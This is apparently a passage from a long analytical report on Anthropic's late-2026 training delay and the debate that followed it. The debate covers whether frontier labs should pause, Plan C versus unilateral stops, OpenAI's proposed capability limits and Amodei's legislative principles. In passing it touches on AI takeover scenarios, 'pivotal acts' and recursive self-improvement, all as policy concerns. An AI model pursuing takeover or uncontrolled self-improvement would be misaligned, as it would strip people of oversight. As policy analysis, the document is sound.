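The delay does bear on two of their disagreements. A company that believed safety was impossible from second place would be unlikely to risk falling behind to improve alignment, so Anthropic either no longer believes this or does not expect to lose much ground. The delay also offers some support for what Amodei said about flexibility. Critics had feared that Anthropic would speed up once it was free of the old pledge, but in November it chose to slow down. No published rule required this, so the decision is better evidence of what its leaders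 want than compliance with a pledge would have been, though it is only one decision and they can reverse it.

In October, Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions on Amodei's list had required large sacrifices from Anthropic, and he saw no nefarious scheme behind any of them. But he thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the decision, sometimes in ways the public could not see. Amodei had remarked that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each item. After Amodei appealed to the same record in the November essay, Mowshowitz repeated on 2 December that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice. An outsider cannot tell from a list of sacrifices which ones the company would have had to make anyway, and the same problem applies to the delay.

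### Critics who accepted the motive

Several of the harshest responses to the delay contain no criticism of Amodei's honesty. Olle Häggström subtitled his post "His promise is so lame I can hardly find words for it", but he objects to how little Amodei offers. His estimate that the 14-day waits would gain less than three months assumes that Anthropic will keep its promise every time.

Lifland commended Amodei for publishing his thoughts and called the essay a step in the right direction. His objections are about how many years of slowdown the world needs and whether it can get them without an agreement with China. They don't depend on whether Amodei was sincere.

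The MisAnthropic Statement, by contrast, had accused Anthropic of using safety as a brand. Its signatories had the least reason to change their minds because of the delay, since they would expect a company that used safety this way to make another safety announcement. But the delay also does little to support their accusation, because a sincere company might have announced the same thing.

Amodei may also believe what his position requires him to believe, which would fall somewhere between honesty and pretence. He holds that good choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz wrote that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy, and complained that he asserts it more than he argues for it. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei could be sincere and still be an unreliable judge of when to stop. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it no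 longer believed AI could be built safely, but that is the belief he would find hardest to give up.

In September, Karpf had granted, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern was genuine. He still did not think the AI industry should police itself, and he wanted people to take Amodei just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

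## Should Anthropic have stopped altogether?

Some safety researchers wanted Amodei to stop building more powerful AI altogether. They had been arguing about this since 31 October, a month before he announced the delay, so most of their arguments are about AI companies in general rather than the six-week delay.

### Amodei's reasons for carrying on

Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely. These mostly explain why he thinks a pause is undesirable. In an earlier interview, he said more about why he thought stopping was impossible. He said that America's adversaries would carry on, and that even his proposals for slight restraints had met opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital.

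How strong the first reason is depends on who stops. If only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be racing China, so an authoritarian state would be only a little more likely to win. The reason is much stronger against a stop by every American company, and it hardly applies to an agreement that includes China.

Amodei started out as a biologist and went into AI hoping to speed up cures, so its benefits matter a great deal to him. A pause would delay those cures, and people would die in the meantime. But the benefits would be lost for good only if nobody ever resumed development, which Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compared people who worry about a permanent stop to someone on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again.

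The third reason is the most important, because if nobody can build AI safely, it hardly matters who builds it first. Amodei adds that if Anthropic ever believed this, "we would stop". The company made a similar promise in 2023, writing that it must not develop or deploy very advanced systems if AI safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable.

Amodei promised to stop if he concluded that superintelligence could not be built safely, but he set no test for deciding this. His promise also does not cover the possibility that a safe method exists but Anthropic has not found it. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for building superintelligence safely, and Amodei's critics want him to stop until somebody does. Anyone who is unsure whether the problem can be solved, as many safety researchers are, would continue under Amodei's rule but stop under the critics' rule.

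### The argument against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose essays have influenced the safety community for years, argued against the critics' position in *Against SURA*. Alexander (2026) named it "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", or SURA, and said it had no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. On his account, SURA's supporters think that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals carry on, and that its employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. He says they also think that a country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China to keep racing.

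Alexander groups the alternatives into two plans. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, which gives researchers time to work on alignment or on making humans more intelligent. In Plan C, which applies if there is no global pause, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, then pause together just before superintelligence. They "burn the lead" by using that time for alignment research, and release a superintelligence they hope is aligned just before a careless rival would overtake them. They wait until then to pause because they will have very advanced AIs to help with the research. Alexander admits that this is dangerous.

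Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks the world will probably not get it. He therefore thinks a large share of humanity's chances depends on Plan C, which needs careful companies in the lead and good alignment teams inside them. If those companies stop, or their most worried employees leave, he expects less careful people to be in charge when it matters most. He thinks SURA would at best make a global pause slightly more likely.

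Some invented numbers show what his argument depends on. Suppose a global pause has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and humanity survives 90 per cent of the time with a pause and 40 per cent of the time under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

and nearly two thirds of it comes from Plan C. If SURA makes Plan C a quarter less likely to work, so that it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, then SURA has to raise the chance of a pause from 20 to 33 per cent just to break even. But if Plan C had only a 5 per cent chance of working in the first place, losing a quarter of that would matter much less. SURA would then break even by raising the chance of a pause from 20 to just over 21 per cent.

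People who think Plan C is nearly hopeless can reasonably support SURA even if it helps only a little politically, but those who think Plan C is a decent backup need much better evidence that stopping would bring about a pause.

Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, sided with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post published on 2 November and sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize. He promised that his views were independent of the sponsorship. Decker argued that a company can take precautions, such as closer monitoring or a delay when something looks risky, only if it has a lead and some market power. He argued that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

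That is a good argument against a stop longer than the company's lead, but a weaker one against a short stop, which uses up only part of the lead. Decker also believes that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, so he sees little to gain from stopping now. Christiano's warning of a possible takeover within six to twelve months would support stopping now, because a company that saved its lead for later might never get to use it.

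### Why stop if rivals won't?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a "damn good reason" to continue. He agreed with Alexander that many of humanity's chances may depend on Plan C, and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he denied that people have to choose between the plans. He wrote that an extreme version of SURA could hurt Plan C, but he expects, without being certain, that reasonable versions would help it on balance.

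The two men may be picturing different scenarios. Anthropic would lose the people it needs for Plan C if every safety researcher left at once, but it loses very little if one researcher leaves and explains why, and the public may learn a lot. Mowshowitz thought the practical differences between their positions were smaller than they first appeared.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is the best evidence that quitting gets attention. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, the political commentator Yglesias (2026) admitted that he had thought little of the news when he first saw it, before it became a huge national story. He had been hearing about AI risk since at least 2021, and blamed his mistake partly on being too familiar with the subject. People in the safety community could easily underestimate, for the same reason, how shocking their ordinary opinions are to everyone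 else.

Yglesias and Kahn both thought the Hugging Face attack had made the story bigger. The tenth researcher to resign will probably get less attention than Coxon did.

Companies can also raise awareness without stopping. In *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, Hornstein reported for The Information that the two companies' slowdown pledges had made more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington alert to the risks. People listen to Amodei partly because he runs a leading AI company, and they might listen less if Anthropic fell behind. But anyone who hears his warnings can ask why he is still building the technology. If Anthropic stopped and explained why, that objection would disappear. No company of Anthropic's size, more than a trillion dollars, has tried this, so nobody knows how governments would respond.

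Some people also worry about what an alarmed public would demand. Grace thinks this fear is exaggerated and that the harm from overregulating AI is tiny compared with the harm from underregulating it.

On 28 November, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacked Plan C on different grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) borrowed a distinction from one of Alexander's own essays. Alexander had called violence a symmetric weapon, because it works as well for bad people as for good ones, and logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right. He had urged his readers to rely on asymmetric weapons, since otherwise they could win only by luck.

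Buterin thinks Plan C is a symmetric weapon. Its supporters reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it first. Any company or government with a high opinion of itself can reason the same way, and if Chinese developers do, everyone speeds up. Buterin compared Plan C with a jingoistic tweet by an American technology entrepreneur and concluded that the two amounted to basically the same plan, despite Alexander's much more thoughtful tone.

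One could reply that some companies are more careful than others, and that people can find evidence of this. But Anthropic's rivals do not have to accept the evidence, and they may speed up anyway. Buterin's moral argument therefore depends partly on whether the other companies would race just as hard if Anthropic were not racing.

Alexander replied within days. According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause that the most safety-minded companies arranged among themselves. He accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one. So he and Buterin both want a bargain, but disagree about what a careful company should do without one. Pace, who strongly dislikes Alexander's position, described it as supporting the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction.

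American competition law may make such a bargain harder. In September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of their paying subscribers. That is only an allegation, but Alexander's second choice does require competitors to agree on a pause, which a company would not need in order to stop by itself.

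Whether rivals would follow matters little to Häggström, who placed himself "squarely on the pro-SURA" side on 2 December. In his metaphor of driving in fog near the Grand Canyon, he wants Amodei to stop the car rather than slow down, because a driver who cannot see the edge may still go over it at a lower speed.

Amodei could answer that driving slowly allows time for safety research, which may show where the edge is. The metaphor also has only one car, while the AI race has several, and if any of them goes over the edge, everybody dies. Stopping Anthropic's car therefore helps if the other drivers brake too, or if Anthropic would have reached the edge first. Steven Adler's acquaintances, who thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed, would presumably expect Anthropic to reach it first.

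Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked for something less absolute. Posting as So8res (2026), he wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* on 19 November that he was not confident what the right thing to do was in such dire circumstances, but was confident that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to "do everything in your power to change the circumstances". Soares thought Amodei had failed at this in September, when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans and Amodei changed the subject.

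Amodei's November essay does better by that standard, because he asks Congress for binding limits on his own company. But he also tells Congress that a pause is infeasible. Politicians who believe him are less likely to attempt one, so he may be helping to make his prediction come true.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed a reversible pause. A leading company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. It would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If its rivals did not pause in response, it would start training again.

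Anthropic defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It can adapt the definition later as other companies and countries join.

A reversible pause limits the damage that worries Alexander and Decker. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, pauses for two months and finds that nobody follows. It has lost at most two months, and still has a small lead, its customers and a larger alignment team.

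Whether anyone would follow depends on what the other companies want. If each would prefer to stop as long as the others did, a visible and costly pause could give them the assurance they need. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If each would prefer to race whatever the others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's pause would only help the others catch up. Amodei and Altman have both called for a coordinated slowdown, which suggests a stag hunt, but a chief executive in a prisoner's dilemma might well do the same.

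A company could instead promise to pause only if its rivals did, and avoid the risk of going first. Irving doubts that companies would find this easier. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing or would do, and they tend not to act on such evidence. His own proposal has a similar weakness, because the company must at some point decide that nobody will follow. If it decides too early, it may miss a rival that was about to join.

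The AI Futures Project also wants to pause first, but its plan is mainly about China. Lifland wrote on 1 December that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. It would go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

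Lifland wants a deal because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He thinks Amodei implies that a domestic slowdown would be enough. Amodei does support cooperation with China and applauded the White House for setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline is much less than an agreement to slow down.

By Amodei's figures for the lead over China, the United States would be at most two to eight months ahead after a complete pause for four months of failed talks. That would be a real loss, but the country would still have a fallback, which Alexander said SURA lacked. The plan also does not imply that Anthropic should stop alone. The Chinese government would learn little about American intentions from one company's pause if OpenAI and Google kept going.

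| Proposal | Who stops | When | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SURA, as Alexander describes it | Any company, employee or country that takes alignment seriously | Now | No plan if the race continues |
| Conditional pause (Irving) | One leading company | Now | Training resumes if others do not pause |
| AI Futures Project's plan (Lifland) | The United States | As soon as possible | Slow development resumes if talks with China fail |
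| Plan C (Alexander) | The safety-minded companies, together | Just before superintelligence | They release their AI just before a careless rival overtakes them |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic, for one pretraining run | November 2026 | Training starts when Anthropic is satisfied with its alignment and security |

Anthropic's delay resembles Irving's pause in that the company acted without an agreement, chose its own definition and moved staff to safety work. But Anthropic did not make the length of the delay depend on its rivals. In Irving's version, a rival that pauses benefits because the first company stays paused too. OpenAI gets no such benefit from matching the November delay, since Anthropic will start training whenever it considers itself ready.

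### Saving the lead for later

On 29 November, the day before the announcement, the LessWrong user CA23 published *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique of what looked like Anthropic's own version of Plan C. CA23 inferred from the company's behaviour that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. After that, it would complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act", the safety community's term for a drastic step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI.

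Amodei would reject this description, since he says Anthropic is not trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. CA23 argues that the strategy is deeply flawed, but first gives several points in its favor: lasting safety from AI is very hard to achieve, few people have fully worked out any plan for achieving it, and the strategy might even be the best available if the risk of misalignment were negligible.

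Other arguments concern what the world would lose if Anthropic dropped out. CA23 says that Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Anthropic's commercial success also gives it influence over policy.

Anthropic would keep some of these advantages at first if it stopped training new models. It could keep selling its current models and doing alignment research, as Irving suggests, though its income and influence would shrink as its rivals' models improved. Even Amodei thinks a company can influence its rivals while trailing them. After the row over the leaked draft bill, many safety advocates no longer saw Anthropic's influence in Washington as a clear benefit.

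CA23's first objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month when it needs one. That would leave very little time for research that has to work on the first serious attempt. Alexander's version of the plan could gain more time because it counts the combined lead of all the safety-minded companies. But those companies would then have to agree to pause just when they had the most to gain from breaking the agreement.

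Anthropic's delay does not fit well with a strategy of saving its lead for the end, because it uses up six weeks of that lead now, when the company's models are less useful for alignment research than later ones will be. The delay is some evidence against CA23's claim that Anthropic races as fast as possible, although the company expects to recover part of the lost time.

Protecting the weights makes sense under Plan C. A thief who copied the weights of Anthropic's best model would immediately wipe out most of its lead, so a company that plans to rely on a lead later should make sure nobody can steal it. Plan C gives a weaker reason for improving alignment now, unless Anthropic thought the next model might already be dangerous to train or use. Critics who want Anthropic to stop altogether would say it should stop because of that possible danger.

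### How OpenAI responded

Amodei's case for staying in the race depends partly on whether other companies copy what Anthropic does. Later on 30 November, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

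They proposed two principles. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the first as "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require a company to show that it had sufficient safeguards before it passed each new capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the leading companies to agree on the limits together. The essay suggests that one way to track progress is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist had also proposed.

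Altman and Brockman went further than Amodei in one respect. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. That is a reason to limit AI even after alignment succeeds, whereas Anthropic will end its delay once it is satisfied with its alignment and security. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

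This promise has the same gap as Amodei's "we would stop", because the company that wants to build the technology decides whether the condition applies. Altman also said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as human capabilities grew. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought the whole proposal was a fancy way of saying there were no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about the pace of AI when he could do something about it himself.

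The essay is weak evidence that Anthropic's restraint is spreading. It came out hours after Amodei's, and OpenAI had probably started working on it before Amodei's appeared. The only OpenAI training delay Lotz mentions was in September, more than two months before Amodei's announcement. The two companies were more likely responding to similar problems with their own models than copying each other's delays, and if either was copying, it might have been Anthropic.

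Better evidence would be a rival that delays a training run it was ready to start, without an incident forcing it to, or that adopts its own waiting period. Either step would put the rival at a disadvantage, and Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Customers may add to that disadvantage. Amodei thinks they sometimes reward responsible practices, but Hornstein found in September that talk of pacing alone had worried some of the start-ups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI. A start-up that depends on getting better models every few months has a reason to prefer a company that doesn't slow down.

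## Did the announcement repair the relationship?

The announcement did not repair the relationship in its first week. Several critics praised parts of Amodei's essay, but none of the four discussed first below, who all commented both before and after 30 November, took back their main complaint. The announcement did narrow the disagreement over what the law should require, mostly because Amodei asked Congress for several things his critics already wanted.

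### The critics before and after

Zvi Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic's policy on federal law improved the most. On 20 October he wrote that Anthropic seemed fine with a compromise he would find unacceptable even on good terms, and that the terms were not good. On 2 December he strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability, but still thought the safety standard Anthropic holds up to its rivals was "woefully inadequate".

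The AI Futures Project praised Amodei's proposal because he had come round to an idea the group already supported. Lifland pointed out that the forecasters had recommended waiting periods, which they called "deployment lags", before Amodei proposed one.

Olle Häggström became more critical, changing the speed in his driving metaphor from 50 km/h to 85 km/h. In September he had to guess how much Amodei would slow down. By December he had a figure of 14 days, much less than he had guessed.

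In October, Charlie Bullock of LawAI attacked the rules for evaluators in Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Amodei now wants the government to license outside testers, which partly meets that objection. But on 1 December Bullock also said that Anthropic's lobbying had undermined AI regulation, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* (2026), a digest of news coverage. That complaint was about what Anthropic had already done, and an essay can only change what it asks for next.

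Dan Hendrycks, Nate Soares and Max Tegmark signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* twelve days before the announcement, so their signatures don't show what they thought of the delay. Of the statement's charges, Amodei then did the most to address the charge of lobbying for self-serving regulation. He offered the 14-day wait in response to the charge of racing towards self-improving AI. The statement also charged Anthropic with weakening its safety pledges. The delay resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, but it covers only one model, and Amodei wrote only that he hoped to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time.

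The signatories did not all want the same thing from Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, had proposed a pause that would end if no rival followed.

Jacob Coxon and Steven Adler also made their best-known criticisms before the delay. When Coxon resigned, he argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful AI. Amodei's proposed law would take part of that decision away from them. But Coxon also spoke at a protest for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei only wants to slow. Adler had asked for pacing that was predictable, verifiable and applied to every frontier company. A legal waiting period would come much closer to that than a six-week delay at one company.

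Anthropic's Evan Hubinger warned in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The delay and the staff moves give its alignment researchers more time and more colleagues, but do not provide such a plan.

### What Amodei wants the law to do

Amodei called his five principles an early outline, and presented them as the least that an effective law should contain:

- a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents
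- mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations they license
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company
- a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones
- a block on training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security

This is a good deal stricter than the draft bill that leaked in October.

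| | Leaked draft | Amodei's essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law overrides several of them | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states may go further in most areas |
| Outside evaluators | They can certify themselves | The government tests models or licenses others to do it |
| What the government can block | A model's release or use | Release, internal use and training |
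| Grounds for blocking | Imminent risk of a disaster above a set size, from one of three causes | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who decides | A federal court | The government, through a "well-defined administrative process" |

The last row matters a lot to the critics. Under the draft, the Commerce Department had to win a court case before it could stop a dangerous model. In an ordinary administrative process, an agency decides and a company can then challenge the decision in court. That is closer to what Mowshowitz argued for in October, which was that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later.

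Semblen noted that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said the draft sets a lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model than the essay implies. If he is right, the draft would cover more models, and the essay would be weaker in that respect.

The comparison also favors the essay, because an outline is easier to agree with than a bill. Some of the worst problems critics found in the draft were in its details, such as the list of harms a judge had to consider. Amodei's five principles are not yet detailed enough to check for similar problems.

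### State laws and liability

In 2025 Amodei publicly fought a proposal that would have barred states from regulating AI and set no federal rules in return. The draft bill therefore surprised people who had considered Anthropic an ally of the states. In the November essay, he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling".

Mowshowitz would allow a federal law to override state laws on frontier AI only on the specific matters it covers, if at all. For everyday uses of AI, he is more open to federal rules replacing state ones on deepfakes, content labelling and child safety. The leaked draft did nearly the reverse, overriding state laws on frontier AI and leaving those on child safety alone. Amodei has moved most of the way towards Mowshowitz's position, but the words "primarily" and "most areas" leave room for exceptions. The argument in October was largely about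 how big those exceptions should be.

They also agree on liability. Amodei wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault, and neither man thinks lawsuits alone can keep AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks lawsuits do not give companies the right incentives, partly because no company can pay out more than it owns. If an accident could do $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $2 trillion stands to lose only a fifth of that, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident.

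### Was the draft bill a mistake or a sign of what Anthropic wanted?

Anthropic had explained why the draft was so much weaker. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote in October that the draft did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. He said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. On this account, the November principles continue the same work.

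Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He thought a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for, and he considered it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering this one as a template in September. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic may have wanted more all along, but a congressional office that saw only the draft would have concluded that even the most safety-minded AI company was content with weak rules.

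Amodei later conceded part of the point. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report published on 7 December, translates his reply on X to an advocate of strong AI rules. In it, he admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a nearly complete bill, and that the section overriding state laws was too broad. In October he had said only that the company could have handled the draft better.

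He treated these as mistakes of execution. He described Anthropic's past approach as pragmatic, seeking the strictest rules that could pass at the time, and said that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had attacked it for this. He cited SB 53 and SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as examples. His critics complained of poor judgement. Congress was unusually willing to act by the autumn of 2026, and they thought Anthropic was still asking for what had been realistic a year or two earlier.

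In his reply, Amodei thanked the advocate and the advocate's colleagues for their work and said he believed they shared the same goals, but he strongly disagreed with what the advocate had written about Anthropic. A week after the essay, he still had to insist that Anthropic would support the five measures it had said it would. He promised to work on state and federal legislation himself over the next few months, and to back bills that fit the principles or try to amend those that don't.

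### Why the first three principles were easy to accept

Lifland wrote that the AI Futures Project supported the first three principles: risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Its forecasters agree on these with a chief executive who calls a pause undesirable, even though they want to pause AI research as soon as possible.

They can agree because these measures mainly produce information. People will want that information whether they expect it to show that AI is manageable or that companies must stop. The measures also take a company little time unless an assessment finds something bad.

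The agreement is weaker on the other two principles, which slow companies down directly. Lifland wanted a longer waiting period and preferred a cap on research computing to Amodei's fifth principle.

### Recursive self-improvement

In her report on the delay, Nolan described recursive self-improvement as a long-standing source of tension between Anthropic and the safety community. Some of the researchers who broke with the company argue that Anthropic has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Amodei's answer is a speed limit, but his critics mostly wanted a ban or at least a much lower limit.

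Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates the dangers of AI to the public, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". He may have been thinking of how often a company could still use one model to help build the next. If training keeps up, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of this a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait about 26. Each round might produce a model that is better at building its successor.

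Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were promoting a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and halt work on advanced AI until the federal government has set up safeguards.

Amodei has a fair reply to those who want to ban recursive self-improvement. Hardly anyone wants to outlaw mundane help from AI, such as writing code to filter training data, so even a ban would need a line between permitted and forbidden uses. A waiting period avoids some of that difficulty by limiting which models a company may use rather than what it may use them for.

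Amodei's proposal would also let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. A two-year wait would come fairly close to what his critics want. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how willing a government agency would be to use that power, and his critics have little reason to assume it would be.

### An agreement with China

In September Amodei proposed that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", as he summarised it in his November essay. In that essay he supports three bills that would tighten controls on AI chip exports but says little about coordination. Lifland, who thinks the United States needs a deal with China, acknowledged that Amodei does not explicitly say a domestic slowdown would be enough.

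The two halves of Amodei's policy may also conflict. Export controls give the United States something to offer in negotiations, but they may convince the Chinese government that America cares more about winning the race than slowing it down.

The critics disagreed with each other on this point. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China. He had not read the three bills in full but supported them based on what he knew. A lead of several months may well be enough for the kind of precautions Amodei proposes, but it would not cover the years of delay Lifland wants.

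Other countries may not be eager to slow down either. Semblen noted that European Union digital ministers responded to the essay by calling for global collaboration on AI safety. But Germany's minister said that Europe was still catching up and that slowing down at its expense was not the best idea.

### Can the risks be made "very small"?

Amodei thinks the risks of AI depend on how people train, test and govern it, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post attributed to him an estimate of a 15 to 25 per cent chance of doom. That estimate is compatible with his view, because it is a forecast that includes the possibility that people choose badly.

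Most of his critics would accept that choices matter, but they doubt that a company that keeps building can make the right ones soon enough.

Lifland does not think researchers are just a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up the research with AI, which he calls nebulous. A year or two is also how much extra time Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland could accept that the right choices would make the risk very small if they included many years of slowdown, but Amodei believes a much shorter slowdown would be enough.

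The disagreement affects how each side sees the delay. If careful work can make the risk very small within a year or two, six weeks of alignment and security work is a useful contribution. If the problem needs a decade, Anthropic has made a slightly safer start on a model it should not be building yet.

### What people may not say publicly

Public statements may make the safety community look friendlier to Anthropic than it is. Hendrycks said that some groups privately supported the MisAnthropic Statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it.

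Outsiders cannot easily check a claim about private conversations, and Hendrycks had an interest in making the support look broad. His organisation, the Center for AI Safety, said in its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" a coalition to sign the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks acknowledged in the organisation's newsletter that it had led the effort.

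But the fear he described is plausible, because Anthropic and the safety community share many people and some funders. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Both have also given a great deal of money to AI safety work. A nonprofit that attacks Anthropic may annoy former colleagues, future employers of its staff or the people who pay for its research.

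Anthropic's stock market debut could strengthen the financial ties. Amodei has said the company contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. At the value Anthropic reached on its first day of trading, that stake would be worth about $88 billion. If even 1 per cent of the fund went to AI safety groups, they would receive nearly $900 million.

Some people with these ties have still spoken out. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, signed the statement. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed it, although Anthropic has mentioned early talks with Hugging Face about evaluating its models.

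People may also keep favourable opinions to themselves. After a month in which prominent researchers called Anthropic dangerous, someone at a campaigning nonprofit might hesitate to praise the delay, and Anthropic's safety staff may expect outsiders to discount anything good they say about their employer. Voting on LessWrong is anonymous, which removes some of this pressure, and voters leaned towards the commenter who defended Anthropic. But only a few people voted, and Anthropic's employees can vote too.
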